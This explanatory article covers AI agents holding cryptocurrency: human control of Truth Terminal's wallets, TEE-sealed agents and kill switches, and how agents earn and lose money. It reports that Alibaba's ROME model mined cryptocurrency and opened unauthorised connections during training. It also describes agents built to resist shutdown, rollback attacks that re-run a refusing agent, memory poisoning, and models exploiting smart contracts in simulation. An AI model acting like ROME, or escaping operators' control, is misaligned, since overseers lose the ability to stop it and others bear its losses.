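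By December Ayrey no longer had sole control of the funds. According to Solana Compass, TechCrunch reported that they could move only after he and other members of a Truth Terminal council had signed off. This might have been an account requiring several signatures, like those described earlier, or just an agreement among people with access to one key. The bot had no vote in either case. If the members fell out, only an account requiring several signatures would stop one of them from taking the money.

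Ayrey used this control most clearly in January 2025, when Fartcoin was near its peak. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey had sold the bot's Fartcoin privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Ayrey negotiated the terms and chose the buyer. Selling privately may also have avoided the price drop that so large a sale could cause on the open market.

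The people who managed Truth Terminal's wallet could spend the money in it and sometimes did. MDZ's claim that the AI made $66 million and cannot spend a cent of it is roughly true only of the software.

The public ledger does not show who was in charge, because it does not record whether a person or a program signed a payment. Much of the evidence comes from Ayrey, who had reasons to make the bot seem independent. Independence made a better story, and he treats the bot as a sovereign being, at least half seriously. His admissions of control are fairly credible because they go against those motives. They are also consistent with the move to new wallets and the private sale.

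Human control probably also kept most of the money from being lost. The model could not give a correct address for its first payment, and a stranger got it to promote a token by threatening to destroy it with a microwave. According to Pirate Wires, it has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoins. These offers had no effect because the bot couldn't move the coins. If it had held the only key and could sign transactions, it might have given everything in the wallet to the first person who asked.

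### A legal owner for the wallets

A chatbot cannot own property, so the coins had to belong to a person or organisation. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that would let Truth Terminal enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Solana Compass identifies it as the Truth Collective, a non-profit meant to hold the bot's wallets. Ayrey presented the foundation as a step towards legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sue in its own name. He told Pirate Wires that he hoped the bot would one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board.

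According to Solana Compass, the project's official wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal. Some accounts describe the foundation as established and others as planned, perhaps because it exists on paper but has not yet taken over the wallets.

If the transfer is completed, it may loosen Ayrey's control more than the wallet did. He can currently change the bot's code or switch it off, and he has a say in every payment. A foundation could outlive him, and its custodians might have a legal duty to use the money for its stated purpose even if he objected. They could pay for servers after he lost interest, or hire someone else to run the model. Truth Terminal would then be outside its original operator's control, but the custodians would still decide whether to fund it.

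## Agents whose keys their makers cannot read

Ayrey could have promised never to touch Truth Terminal's wallet, but nobody could have checked whether he kept his promise. He had the passwords and the keys, and people cannot choose to forget a password they have seen. *setting your pet rock free*, a post by the AI company Nous Research, makes this complaint about Truth Terminal and proposes a hardware solution.

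These agents rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. If an agent's software creates a private key inside a TEE and never releases it, the agent can sign payments with that key but its developers cannot.

### From loaded code to a signed statement

A TEE shuts out even the server's operating system and the software that divides one server among several cloud customers. Allen and colleagues note that most mobile phones contain a TEE, which may protect the face data that unlocks the phone. Intel and AMD have more recently added TEEs to their server processors.

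An agent gets sole control of a wallet in four steps:

1. The developer loads the agent's program, and the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The program generates a private key inside the TEE and derives the wallet's address from it.
3. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement and a short piece of data chosen by the program, such as the address.
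4. An outsider checks the signature, builds the program from its published source code and compares the hash with the measurement.

Nous Research lists the main contents of an attestation from Intel's TDX, one of the server designs. The attestation includes a hash of the whole software image and its starting settings, a field for the program's own data, and a chain of signatures that leads back to Intel's public key. It also shows whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure.

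These checks establish that a genuine processor ran a particular program and that the program reported a particular address, but not that the program keeps its key secret. A program that emailed the key to its developer would get an equally valid attestation, so somebody also has to read the source code. An attestation also doesn't show that the agent makes good decisions or receives true information. It describes the code that was running when the processor signed it, so a later version of the code needs a new attestation.

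Allen and colleagues explain that TEEs are designed to resist software attacks. The newer server versions run faster partly because their designers gave up some protection against physical attacks. These attacks are still difficult, but someone with physical access to the machine has options that a remote administrator lacks.

A smart contract can hold coins without a private key, but running the agent as a contract would require every node to run its language model, at enormous expense, and the contract could keep nothing secret. For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who had deployed decentralized agents, and one developer called a trusted execution environment (TEE) the only workable solution. The language model can also run in a TEE. Nvidia made this mode generally available on its H100 in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite slowdowns of less than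 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

### A week without the passwords

According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, tee_hee launched on 29 October 2024 and was the first AI agent in a TEE. The agent used software from Phala, which runs a network of servers with TEEs. People from Nous Research and two blockchain groups, Teleport and Flashbots, built it. It posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether.

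Giving it sole control of the wallet was easy, because the program generated the key inside the TEE. The X account was harder, since the developers had created it and knew the password. Software in the TEE logged in to the account and its linked email address, changed both passwords and removed the other ways to get in. It then obtained an attestation containing the account's name. The program was written to request this only after changing the password, so a valid attestation was evidence that the developers had locked themselves out.

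The developers kept two ways to end the experiment. After seven days, the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that a person could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The agent also ran on a single machine, which the developers noted they could unplug. They could not log in to that machine, and they said they could not modify the agent while it was running. The post describes the release of the account credentials but not of the wallet's key. If nobody had a copy of that key, switching off the machine for good would have made any coins in the wallet permanently inaccessible.

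The model ran outside the sealed environment. The agent's program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by other companies, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. OpenRouter could have changed what tee_hee wrote without knowing any of its passwords. Outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the program or its stored memories, but not which model had written a post.

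Strangers could still make money from the agent's name. According to Phala, 34 minutes after the developers announced the experiment on X, somebody created a memecoin called TEE. Nous Research said it had no connection to any token.

tee_hee showed that developers can give up an account and a wallet in a way that others can verify. Its developers had planned for only a week of exclusive control, so the experiment was never a test of whether such an agent could last.

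### Spore.fun and its kill switches

Spore.fun was meant to run for much longer. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched it on 25 December 2024 with the rule that only AI may create AI. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it through the agents' posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its core developers. Each agent ran in Phala's TEEs on ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building agents with wallets. (Hu and Rong describe tee_hee as the first full use of ElizaOS in a TEE, but Nous Research's post doesn't mention the toolkit.)

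A new agent issued its own memecoin and was supposed to pay for its computing power out of the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was programmed to destroy itself, and its remaining money would go to a common fund.

The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

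The developers had more control than the rule about AI creating AI implies. After automated traders bought up new coins at launch, the developers rewrote the launch procedure for the second generation and again for the third. Hu and Rong argue that these patches were crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need so much help are really evolving "in the wild". Human holders of a parent's token could also vote on its offspring's traits, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

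Spore.fun's developers could update its agents and shut them down, even though the agents' keys were in sealed hardware. One of the developers interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* says the server automatically stopped running an agent if the market value of its coin fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will. According to the same interviewee, updates can require one person's key, several people's signatures or a vote recorded on a blockchain.

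The TEE protected each agent's memory from the machine's owner, but anyone with an X account could add to it, because the agent stored the replies it received on X and drew on them when it wrote new posts. According to the developer, people spammed one agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed that it owned the token.

Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, responded differently when a developer proposed adding community-suggested traits to their offspring. Adam posted that he wanted no "human-interaction features" in his children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored memories and to chance in the model's output, and reject the idea that either agent made a conscious choice. Tong, a human, responded to the posts by setting different rules for the two family lines.

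### Freysa and Oasis

Freysa, another AI agent project, used Amazon's version of the technology. Its code repository, *nitriding agent*, explains how to start a sealed program on a rented Amazon server and compare its measurement with the hash of the published code. Amazon both owns the server and signs the attestation, so outsiders have to trust one company for both. A published hash lets people notice when the code has changed, but it doesn't prevent the developer from starting a new version. Amazon and whoever controls the Amazon account can each stop the server.

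Marino and Juels cite a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of TEEs, that lets developers deploy "trustless" agents that can make payments and create smart contracts. At least one company is using Oasis to build agents for financial services. The power to update or stop an agent depends on how its developer sets it up.

Oasis' *The Future of Crypto x AI* sets demanding conditions for trusting an agent. Its code should be open source and audited, and anyone who compiles it should get exactly the same program. Otherwise, an outsider learns very little from a matching hash. The agent should run in a TEE that repeatedly attests to its code on a blockchain, so that people can spot later changes. A decentralized service should manage the agent's keys. Such a service can release a key to a second machine running the approved program if the first one fails. Oasis sells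 this kind of infrastructure, but these conditions address real gaps in a single attestation.

### Who can still interfere

Even with its key sealed, an agent depends on several parties that control parts of its infrastructure.

| Party | Could it get the key? | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's owner | Not by ordinary means; possibly through a physical attack | Yes, by cutting the power |
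| Hardware maker | Possibly, through a design flaw or a false attestation | Not directly, but others may refuse to deal with an agent whose hardware is no longer considered secure |
| Whoever approves updates | Yes, if they can install code that releases it | Yes |
| Outside model provider | No | Yes, unless the agent can switch to another model |
| Social media platform | No | It can close the agent's account, but the program and wallet would remain |

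X was especially important to Spore.fun, because an agent funded by a memecoin needs an audience. Between January and April 2025, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 95% of them replies to other accounts. X requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and it can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. Suspension was a bigger threat to the agent than X's daily limit of 2,400 posts, since it averaged fewer than 150 a day.

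Hu and colleagues nevertheless claim that decentralized agents can run forever if they pay for their computing power, and that "no higher power can control or shut them down." Their own interviews give good reason to doubt that this describes existing agents. One developer said that most agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data or their access to outside services. Another pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them are not on a blockchain. The interviewees' admissions about the technology's limits are more persuasive than their hopes for it, because most of them build or invest in it.

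### Old states and second copies

A machine's owner can also interfere without reading the key or switching the agent off for good. A program in a TEE loses its working memory when it stops, so it saves its state to disk in encrypted form, a procedure called sealing. The owner can't read or edit the saved file, but can keep old copies of it.

*The Forking Way* (2024) describes rollback attacks, in which a program's owner restarts it from an old saved state. Suppose a program f starts in state s₀. After an input i₁ its state is s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), and after a second input i₂ it should be s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). If the owner stops the program after it has saved s₁ and restarts it with s₀, it computes f(s₀, i₂) instead, as though i₁ had never happened. The file containing s₀ is genuine, so checking its encryption reveals nothing wrong.

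For example, an agent's program might limit its spending to 100 USDC a day. The agent pays out 60 USDC and records the amount in a file. It should reject a second request for 60, because the total would be 120. But if the owner has since restored a copy of the file saved before the first payment, the agent finds no record of that payment and makes the second.

In a forking attack, copies of the program continue from valid states and their histories diverge. The owner could start two copies from s₀ and send one request to each. Each would approve 60 USDC with no record of the other. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that users cannot reliably detect the fork unless they communicate directly with each other, because each copy's answers may look consistent on their own.

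The blockchain limits the damage, because restoring a file doesn't undo a payment on the public ledger and two copies of an agent can't spend the same coins twice. But the copies can still break rules that exist only in the agent's memory. A spending limit set in a smart contract is safer in this respect because the ledger keeps the running total. An agent can also check its saved state against a record on the blockchain, but it has to verify that record itself because the machine's owner may control its network connection.

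Language models create an additional problem because the same request can produce different answers. Suppose an agent would approve a bad payment 5% of the time. If the owner could restore the agent's earlier state after every refusal, erasing its memory of having refused, the chance of at least one approval in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ordinary agents have similar weaknesses, since many agent frameworks let users return to an earlier point in a task. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this with Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. In one scenario, a manager approved the deletion of Alice's data. An employee then returned the agent to the moment after the approval and had it delete Bob's data as well. The paper proposes that restoring an agent should never repeat an irreversible action or make a used permission valid again.

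*Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrated related attacks on several frameworks without altering any saved files. In one, a rollback restored a malicious version of some code but kept the result of a security check that a clean version had passed. An agent with a wallet needs protection from both kinds of error.

### When someone cuts the power

A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides two of the three classic goals of computer security: confidentiality, which keeps the key secret, and integrity, which keeps the program unchanged. It does not provide the third, availability, which keeps the system running. Unlike a blockchain, an agent on one sealed machine has no other computers to take over its work if that machine stops.

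Sealing the key changes what an operator gives up by switching the agent off. The operator of an ordinary agent can stop it and then move its money. If the only copy of the key is in a trusted execution environment, turning the machine off stops the payments but leaves the coins in the wallet, where nobody can return them to investors or to people the agent has harmed. The operator may therefore hesitate to turn the agent off, even though the switch works.

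Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma in designing a better kill switch for AI agents. Developers run agents in trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that users don't have to trust a person, and a kill switch gives a person control again. Without a kill switch, however, the TEE may prevent anyone from correcting a faulty agent. One interviewee suggested letting a group jointly approve updates or freeze an agent. No single person would be in charge, but users would have to trust the group.

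An agent can survive the loss of its machine only if someone or something restarts it elsewhere with its saved state, access to its key and a model to run on. The key-management services that protect agents against hardware failure could help with this, but they could also make a deliberate shutdown less certain. A developer at a cloud company told Hu and colleagues that it is very difficult to prove that an agent "has been irreversibly shut down and won't re-spin up." An owner who turns off the agent's machine may not know whether another copy is running on someone else's.

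## How AI agents earn and lose cryptocurrency

An agent with a wallet still needs a source of money, which could be gifts and token sales, trading, paid work, mining or theft. The evidence for each of these differs greatly. Income that people produce in an agent's name may stop when they lose interest, but the agent could keep earning from its own work without them.

### Gifts and tokens

AI agents have brought in the most money so far by attracting attention. Truth Terminal's coins were gifts from strangers, but many agent projects issue their own token and sell it to the public. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) report in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that developers had launched over 17,000 agents on one platform, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025. The platform's pricing formula raises the price of a new token as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay the least.

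*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a survey by Ante of 306 projects, in which memes and market sentiment drove 44% of the projects and trading and analytics made up only 13%. *Toward Web 4.0* argues that agents built to maximise their returns currently end up speculating in tokens instead of providing useful services.

Much of what buyers pay for an agent's token never reaches the agent, because after the launch they usually buy from earlier holders. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but its treasury (the assets the agent manages) peaked at $2,244. Eliza, the flagship agent of the ElizaOS toolkit, had a token worth $2.7 billion and a treasury of $23 million.

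The model's posts may attract buyers, but people create the token, promote it and decide what to pay for it. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that the founders of successful agents tended to identify themselves publicly, which suggests buyers judged the founders as well as the software. The income can also disappear quickly. Agent tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, while SOL, Solana's own coin, fell by at most 54% during the study period.

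### Whether the agents really trade

Many projects present their agents as traders that manage pooled money. Yu and colleagues tried to find out how many of these agents actually do this. One of the three belongs to IC3, an academic research initiative on cryptocurrencies, and the other two work for Pantera Capital, which invests in the industry. They surveyed more than 1,900 AI-tagged projects and classified 1,035 as trading or investment agents on permissionless networks. They then selected ten of these for closer study, favouring the largest of each type.

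Researchers judged the autonomy of ten agents by what each was built to do, whether outsiders could trace its trades, and what developers said about the technology. Only three actively traded pooled funds. Two put money into products that pay a return, and five gave advice or simulated trades. One of the advisers, TrueNorth, can help carry out a trade from the user's own wallet, but only after the user approves it.

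Even for the four agents that had public blockchain addresses, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether software or a person had started a given trade, because the ledger does not record that. The public ElizaOS code doesn't settle the question either, because trading is an optional add-on to the toolkit and outsiders cannot check which add-ons a particular agent uses.

Core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals gave interviews for the paper. The Virtuals team said most agents on its platform were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level."

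The conclusion that most of these agents show no clear evidence of trading autonomously therefore rests on ten selected projects and interviews with two teams. Nobody inspected all 1,900 projects for autonomy, and some agents may trade by themselves without leaving proof. The interviews are more persuasive than the project reviews, since both teams had an interest in making their agents sound capable.

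### Who made money from the tokens

Yu and colleagues also estimated the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana. At the market's peak, these wallets were more than $2.4 billion ahead overall, but by the end of February 2026 they were $191.7 million behind. About 62% of the wallets had lost money and 28% had made money. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets, or less than 0.3% of all those studied) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains.

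The total loss was spread unevenly. About $166 million of the net loss came from Aiccelerate DAO, which had fewer than 10,000 wallets, based on multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. The typical holder lost little, as the median result ranged from roughly zero to a loss of about $30, depending on the project. Holders of the token associated with Truth Terminal were $24.1 million ahead as a group.

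These results are for people who bought tokens. The agents' treasuries were $34.3 million ahead in total, mostly in unrealized gains, but Yu and colleagues found that a treasury's gains did not reliably reach the token's holders. The treasuries held other coins, many of them small and hard to sell, so treasuries and token holders were exposed to different prices.

Gifts also distort the method's results. It compares each wallet's balance from one day to the next, counts any increase as a purchase at that day's price and any decrease as a sale, and matches sales with the oldest purchases. If a fan sends an agent 1,000 coins when they trade at $1 each, and the price then falls to 20 cents, the method records a loss of $800, although the agent is $200 better off than before the gift. This may partly explain why Truth Terminal's treasury shows a loss.

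### Trading skill

A treasury can gain value because its agent trades well or because the assets it holds have risen in price. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) notes that researchers have measured the market for agent tokens but not how well the agents trade.

Controlled tests of AI trading agents are not encouraging, though they date from 2025 and newer models may do better. Yu and colleagues cite a four-month test by Chen and colleagues in which most agents did worse than an investor who bought and held shares in large American companies. Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies and found that general intelligence did not translate into trading ability. Qian and colleagues found that the design of the software around the model affected profits more than the choice of model.

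The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team hoped to build a marketplace where people would supply private knowledge and agents would trade on it, so an agent's profits would depend partly on what people told it.

A public wallet address lets outsiders check an agent's trading record, but it also helps rivals anticipate the agent's orders and trade ahead of them. An agent that hides its wallet avoids some of these losses, but its investors then have to take its results on trust.

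### Paid work

An agent that completes a job for a customer has produced the income itself, even if an operator collects the payment. The best evidence on how much freelance work agents could do comes from the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200 (the average was $632.60). Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

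When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects successfully. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, from an earlier count of 218 projects.) The best score rose about sixfold in less than a year, but agents still fail most of the projects.

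The agents did not earn anything in these tests, and a successful project might not have made a profit. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable piece of work would cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950,

which is more than the average project paid. With a limit of $50, the same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives about $600. Actual costs were probably lower, because the center chose the limits so that relatively few attempts would reach them.

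An agent would also need to know which of its work was good enough to deliver. The center built an automated judge from an AI model and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators approved 8.3%, so more than half of the work it approved would have disappointed the client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it.

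The benchmark leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients. A freelancer has to find customers, agree on a price, answer questions and deal with complaints, and an agent without an operator would have to do all of this too. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could automate whole professions. An operator who handles the customers can make money from an agent's work much sooner than an agent could alone.

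### Mining on someone else's machines

Some blockchains pay miners for contributing computing power. An agent could mine without finding customers, but it would have to pay for the machines. Competition among miners tends to push their income down towards the cost of running efficient hardware, so an agent that rents ordinary processors at market prices would usually lose money, though it could profit if somebody else paid for them.

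*Let It Flow*, a technical report from 2025, describes such a case during the training of ROME, an AI agent model developed at Alibaba. The team was using reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards it for success. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach computers on the internal network.

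The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the model was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the model had started the steps that caused it. The team also found that the model had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

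None of the tasks included instructions to mine cryptocurrency or required it. *Let It Flow* (2025) calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, and concludes that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability." In response, the team created training examples in which an agent had similar opportunities for unsafe actions but chose safe ones.

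The firewall alerts and the training logs are separate records, so the match between them is good evidence that the model started the mining. The reason is much less clear. "Instrumental" suggests a step towards another goal, but the team does not identify one. It also does not report the amount mined or name a wallet. Mining software needs an address for its rewards, so knowing whose address the model used would help to show whether it could have spent the coins or had merely reproduced an example from its training data. The case shows that a model can divert computing power without instruction, but not that a model has earned money for its own use.

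### Theft from smart contracts

A mistake in a smart contract's code may let an outsider take the money the contract holds. In a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI models could find and exploit such mistakes. Their benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models worked on copies in a simulator, so no one lost money. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and 12 later attacks.

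| Contracts tested | Models | Money taken in simulation | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 attacked between 2020 and 2025 | Ten models combined | $550.1 million | Not reported |
| Contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs in 2025 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | $4.6 million | Not reported |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | GPT-5 | $3,694 | $3,476 |
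| 12 with attacks reported in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | $35 million | Not reported |

The $550.1 million is a poor guide to what a model could steal, because the models may have learned about many of the attacks during training. Limiting the test to later attacks reduces this problem, but two contracts account for 92% of the resulting $4.6 million. The amount taken depends mainly on how much a contract holds, so the rise from $4.6 million to $35 million partly reflects a different set of contracts. Comparing models on the same 12 contracts is more informative. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took about $15 million more than the next-best model.

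Only the test on contracts without known flaws compared income with costs. A run on one contract cost $1.22 on average. GPT-5 found flaws in two of the 2,849 contracts, so the average cost per discovery was $1,738. The average income per discovery was $1,847, which left a profit of $109. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall as models improve and use less computing per success.

The profit would have been harder to collect outside the simulator, where a thief has to act before rescuers and other thieves do. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. A real attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the AI had found the flaw. The simulator also gave each agent a million coins, far more capital than most real agents have.

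People chose the targets, told the models to attack and paid for the computation. The results show that models are technically able to make money this way, but not that an agent would decide to steal or could do so without a person's support. Access to the model is another constraint. Cheng and colleagues say Mythos Preview's ability to develop attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing it to the general public, although they expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

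### How agents lose it

Agents that hold money are also targets for theft. In March 2025 an attacker took about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X. Its maintainer said the attacker had gained access to the agent's control dashboard and queued replies that made it send the money. By this account, the attacker had not tricked the model with a public message, so a cap on payments from the wallet would have been more useful than a model that was harder to manipulate.

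An agent that reads public messages would protect money poorly even if its dashboard were secure. A language model receives its operator's instructions and strangers' posts as text, and it does not reliably distinguish the text it should obey from the rest. One of the Spore.fun agents came to believe that it owned a token because people kept telling it so. Agents can also make expensive mistakes without being attacked. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own memecoin, sent a stranger far more than he had asked for, and no bank could reverse the payment.

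Attackers can also keep trying at almost no cost. A small chance of success on each attempt adds up, as it does when the owner of the machine an agent runs on restarts it after every refusal, and attackers who send messages can learn from each refusal. One successful attempt may cost the agent everything it can spend.

An agent that stays off social media is still at risk from malicious instructions, because it reads web pages, files and the output of other software. When Alibaba's team built tests for ROME, it put malicious instructions in code files and tool descriptions as well as in direct requests.

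Agents that trade on public opinion can also be manipulated through it. The ElizaOS team wanted its agents to turn social media sentiment into trading signals, especially for small memecoins. Someone who owns such a coin could flood X with praise for it, wait for the agents to buy and then sell to them at a higher price. The posts would contain no instructions for a security filter to detect, and the agents would lose money while following their trading rules.

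## Why a wallet's listed value is not money it can spend

Websites that track wallets value every token at the price of its latest trade, even if that trade was for only a few dollars. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Truth Terminal's Fartcoin holding was worth about $40,000 when the bot received it and then rose by 62,400%. This implies a value of about $25 million, although nobody had yet paid the bot for the coins.

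A wallet's listed value is the number of tokens it holds multiplied by the current price, and market capitalisation is the same calculation for all the tokens in existence. People often mistake market capitalisation for the amount that buyers have put into a token. If a billion tokens exist and the price rises from 5 to 10 cents, market capitalisation rises by $50 million, but the purchases that moved the price may have cost far less.

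A seller needs liquidity, which is how much of a token people can sell before its price falls substantially. In 2026, Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* gave GOAT's market capitalisation as $10.15 million and its liquidity as $523,000. Liquidity figures usually count both the token and the coins available to pay for it. If this one does, GOAT's holders together could have taken out only about half of that, or $260,000, until new buyers arrived.

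### How a trading pool pays a seller

Memecoins trade mostly through automated market makers, which are smart contracts that each hold a pool of two coins and swap one for the other at a price calculated from the amounts in the pool. Usually, anyone can deposit coins in the pool and earn a share of the trading fees. Sellers don't need to find a buyer, because the contract always offers a price.

The best-known design keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool has x tokens and y dollars (in practice, a stablecoin or a coin such as SOL). The price for a very small trade is y/x. When someone sells d tokens to the pool, it has x + d tokens, so its dollars must fall to xy/(x + d) to keep the product at xy. Ignoring fees, the seller receives the difference:

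y − xy/(x + d) = yd/(x + d).

For example, a pool with 10 million tokens and $1 million has a price of 10 cents. A wallet with another 10 million tokens therefore has a listed value of $1 million. Selling them all brings in

$1 million × 10 million / 20 million = $500,000.

The pool now has 20 million tokens and $500,000, so the price is 2.5 cents. The seller received 5 cents per token on average, half the starting price. Traders call this shortfall slippage.

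| Tokens sold | Listed value | Proceeds | Slippage | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $90,909 | 9% | 8.3 cents |
| 10 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 50% | 2.5 cents |
| 100 million | $10 million | $909,091 | 91% | 0.08 cents |
| 1 billion | $100 million | $990,099 | 99% | 0.001 cents |

The listed value can exceed the dollars in the pool, but the proceeds never can, because d/(x + d) is always less than 1.

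In terms of the listed value, V = dy/x, the seller receives Vy/(V + y). To get at least 90% of the listed value, the seller needs a pool that holds at least nine times the listed value in dollars.

### Selling in a real market

The formula describes a sale into one pool while nobody else is trading. If the token has a second pool of the same size, the seller can put 5 million tokens into each and receive about $667,000 in total instead of $500,000. Popular coins also trade on exchanges run by companies, where buyers post offers in advance.

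Splitting a sale into smaller parts does not raise more money by itself. In the example, a first sale of 5 million tokens brings in $333,333 and a second brings in $166,667, again totaling $500,000. Waiting helps only if other people buy in between and push the price back up. In 2026, DexPaprika's *SOL/GOAT Pool* recorded $10,700 of purchases in one GOAT pool over 24 hours. At that rate, a seller who only matched those purchases would need more than three months to sell $1 million worth of tokens. Meanwhile, depositors could withdraw their coins from the pool, leaving less money for sellers.

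A famous seller has another problem, because traders watch the wallet and may sell when its owner does. They might think the owner knows something they don't, or just want to sell before the price falls further.

### Truth Terminal's millions

In January 2025, Ayrey sold some of the bot's Fartcoin privately to try to avoid both slippage and a panic. According to Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, the deal covered 15 million coins, whose listed value two days later was about $22 million. The bot kept more than $7.4 million worth. Neither Vasileva nor CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) gives the price the buyer paid, so the discount is unknown.

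The sale still affected the market once Ayrey disclosed it and said he had used the proceeds to buy GOAT. Within a day, GOAT was up 16% and Fartcoin was down 16%. Most other coins were falling too, so the sale may not explain all of Fartcoin's drop. GOAT's rise is better evidence that traders reacted to the disclosure, though Ayrey had also promised to donate his own GOAT to the bot at some point, which may also have raised the price.

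The rest of the wallet was harder to sell. Vasileva reports that it contained more than 500 donated memecoins and had a listed value of $43 million, over $25 million of it in a single coin called BORI. Selling these coins quickly would essentially have killed the projects behind them. (The peak figure of $66 million covered wallets linked to Ayrey as well as the bot, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*.)

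SCOOP, another donated coin, is an extreme case. Its creators sent Truth Terminal half the supply, following an old chatbot transcript that asked for that share. Blockworks reported that the gift's listed value was over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day. Trading pools could hold at most the other half of the supply, so they held no more coins than Truth Terminal did. Under the constant-product rule, selling the whole gift at once would therefore have brought in no more than half its listed value, and probably much less, because other holders had some of the remaining coins.

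GOAT was probably much easier to sell. Arkham's figure of $635,000 for the wallet's GOAT in October 2024 did not account for the size of the coin's pools. To get 90% of that amount in a single sale, Ayrey would have needed pools with about $5.7 million in other coins. Pools of that size are plausible, since Blockworks then ranked GOAT as the ninth most valuable memecoin, but the wallet's listed value does not show whether they existed.

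The price of GOAT was a bigger risk than slippage. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, reports that it fell by 50% in a day in October 2024 after a typing error made traders suspect that a person was writing the bot's posts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes Ayrey as saying that misunderstandings about how the bot worked could move the price "really drastically". The coin recovered, but by 19 December it was about 60% below its peak, according to figures from Fortune (2024).

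By 2026 a GOAT cost about 1.3 cents, and the pool that DexPaprika tracks had combined reserves of $1.31 million. Under the constant-product rule, half of this, or $655,000, would be SOL. The 1.93 million GOAT from October 2024 would have had a listed value of about $25,000 but sold for about $24,000. The fall in price had removed 96% of the original value, while slippage would have taken only 4% of what was left.

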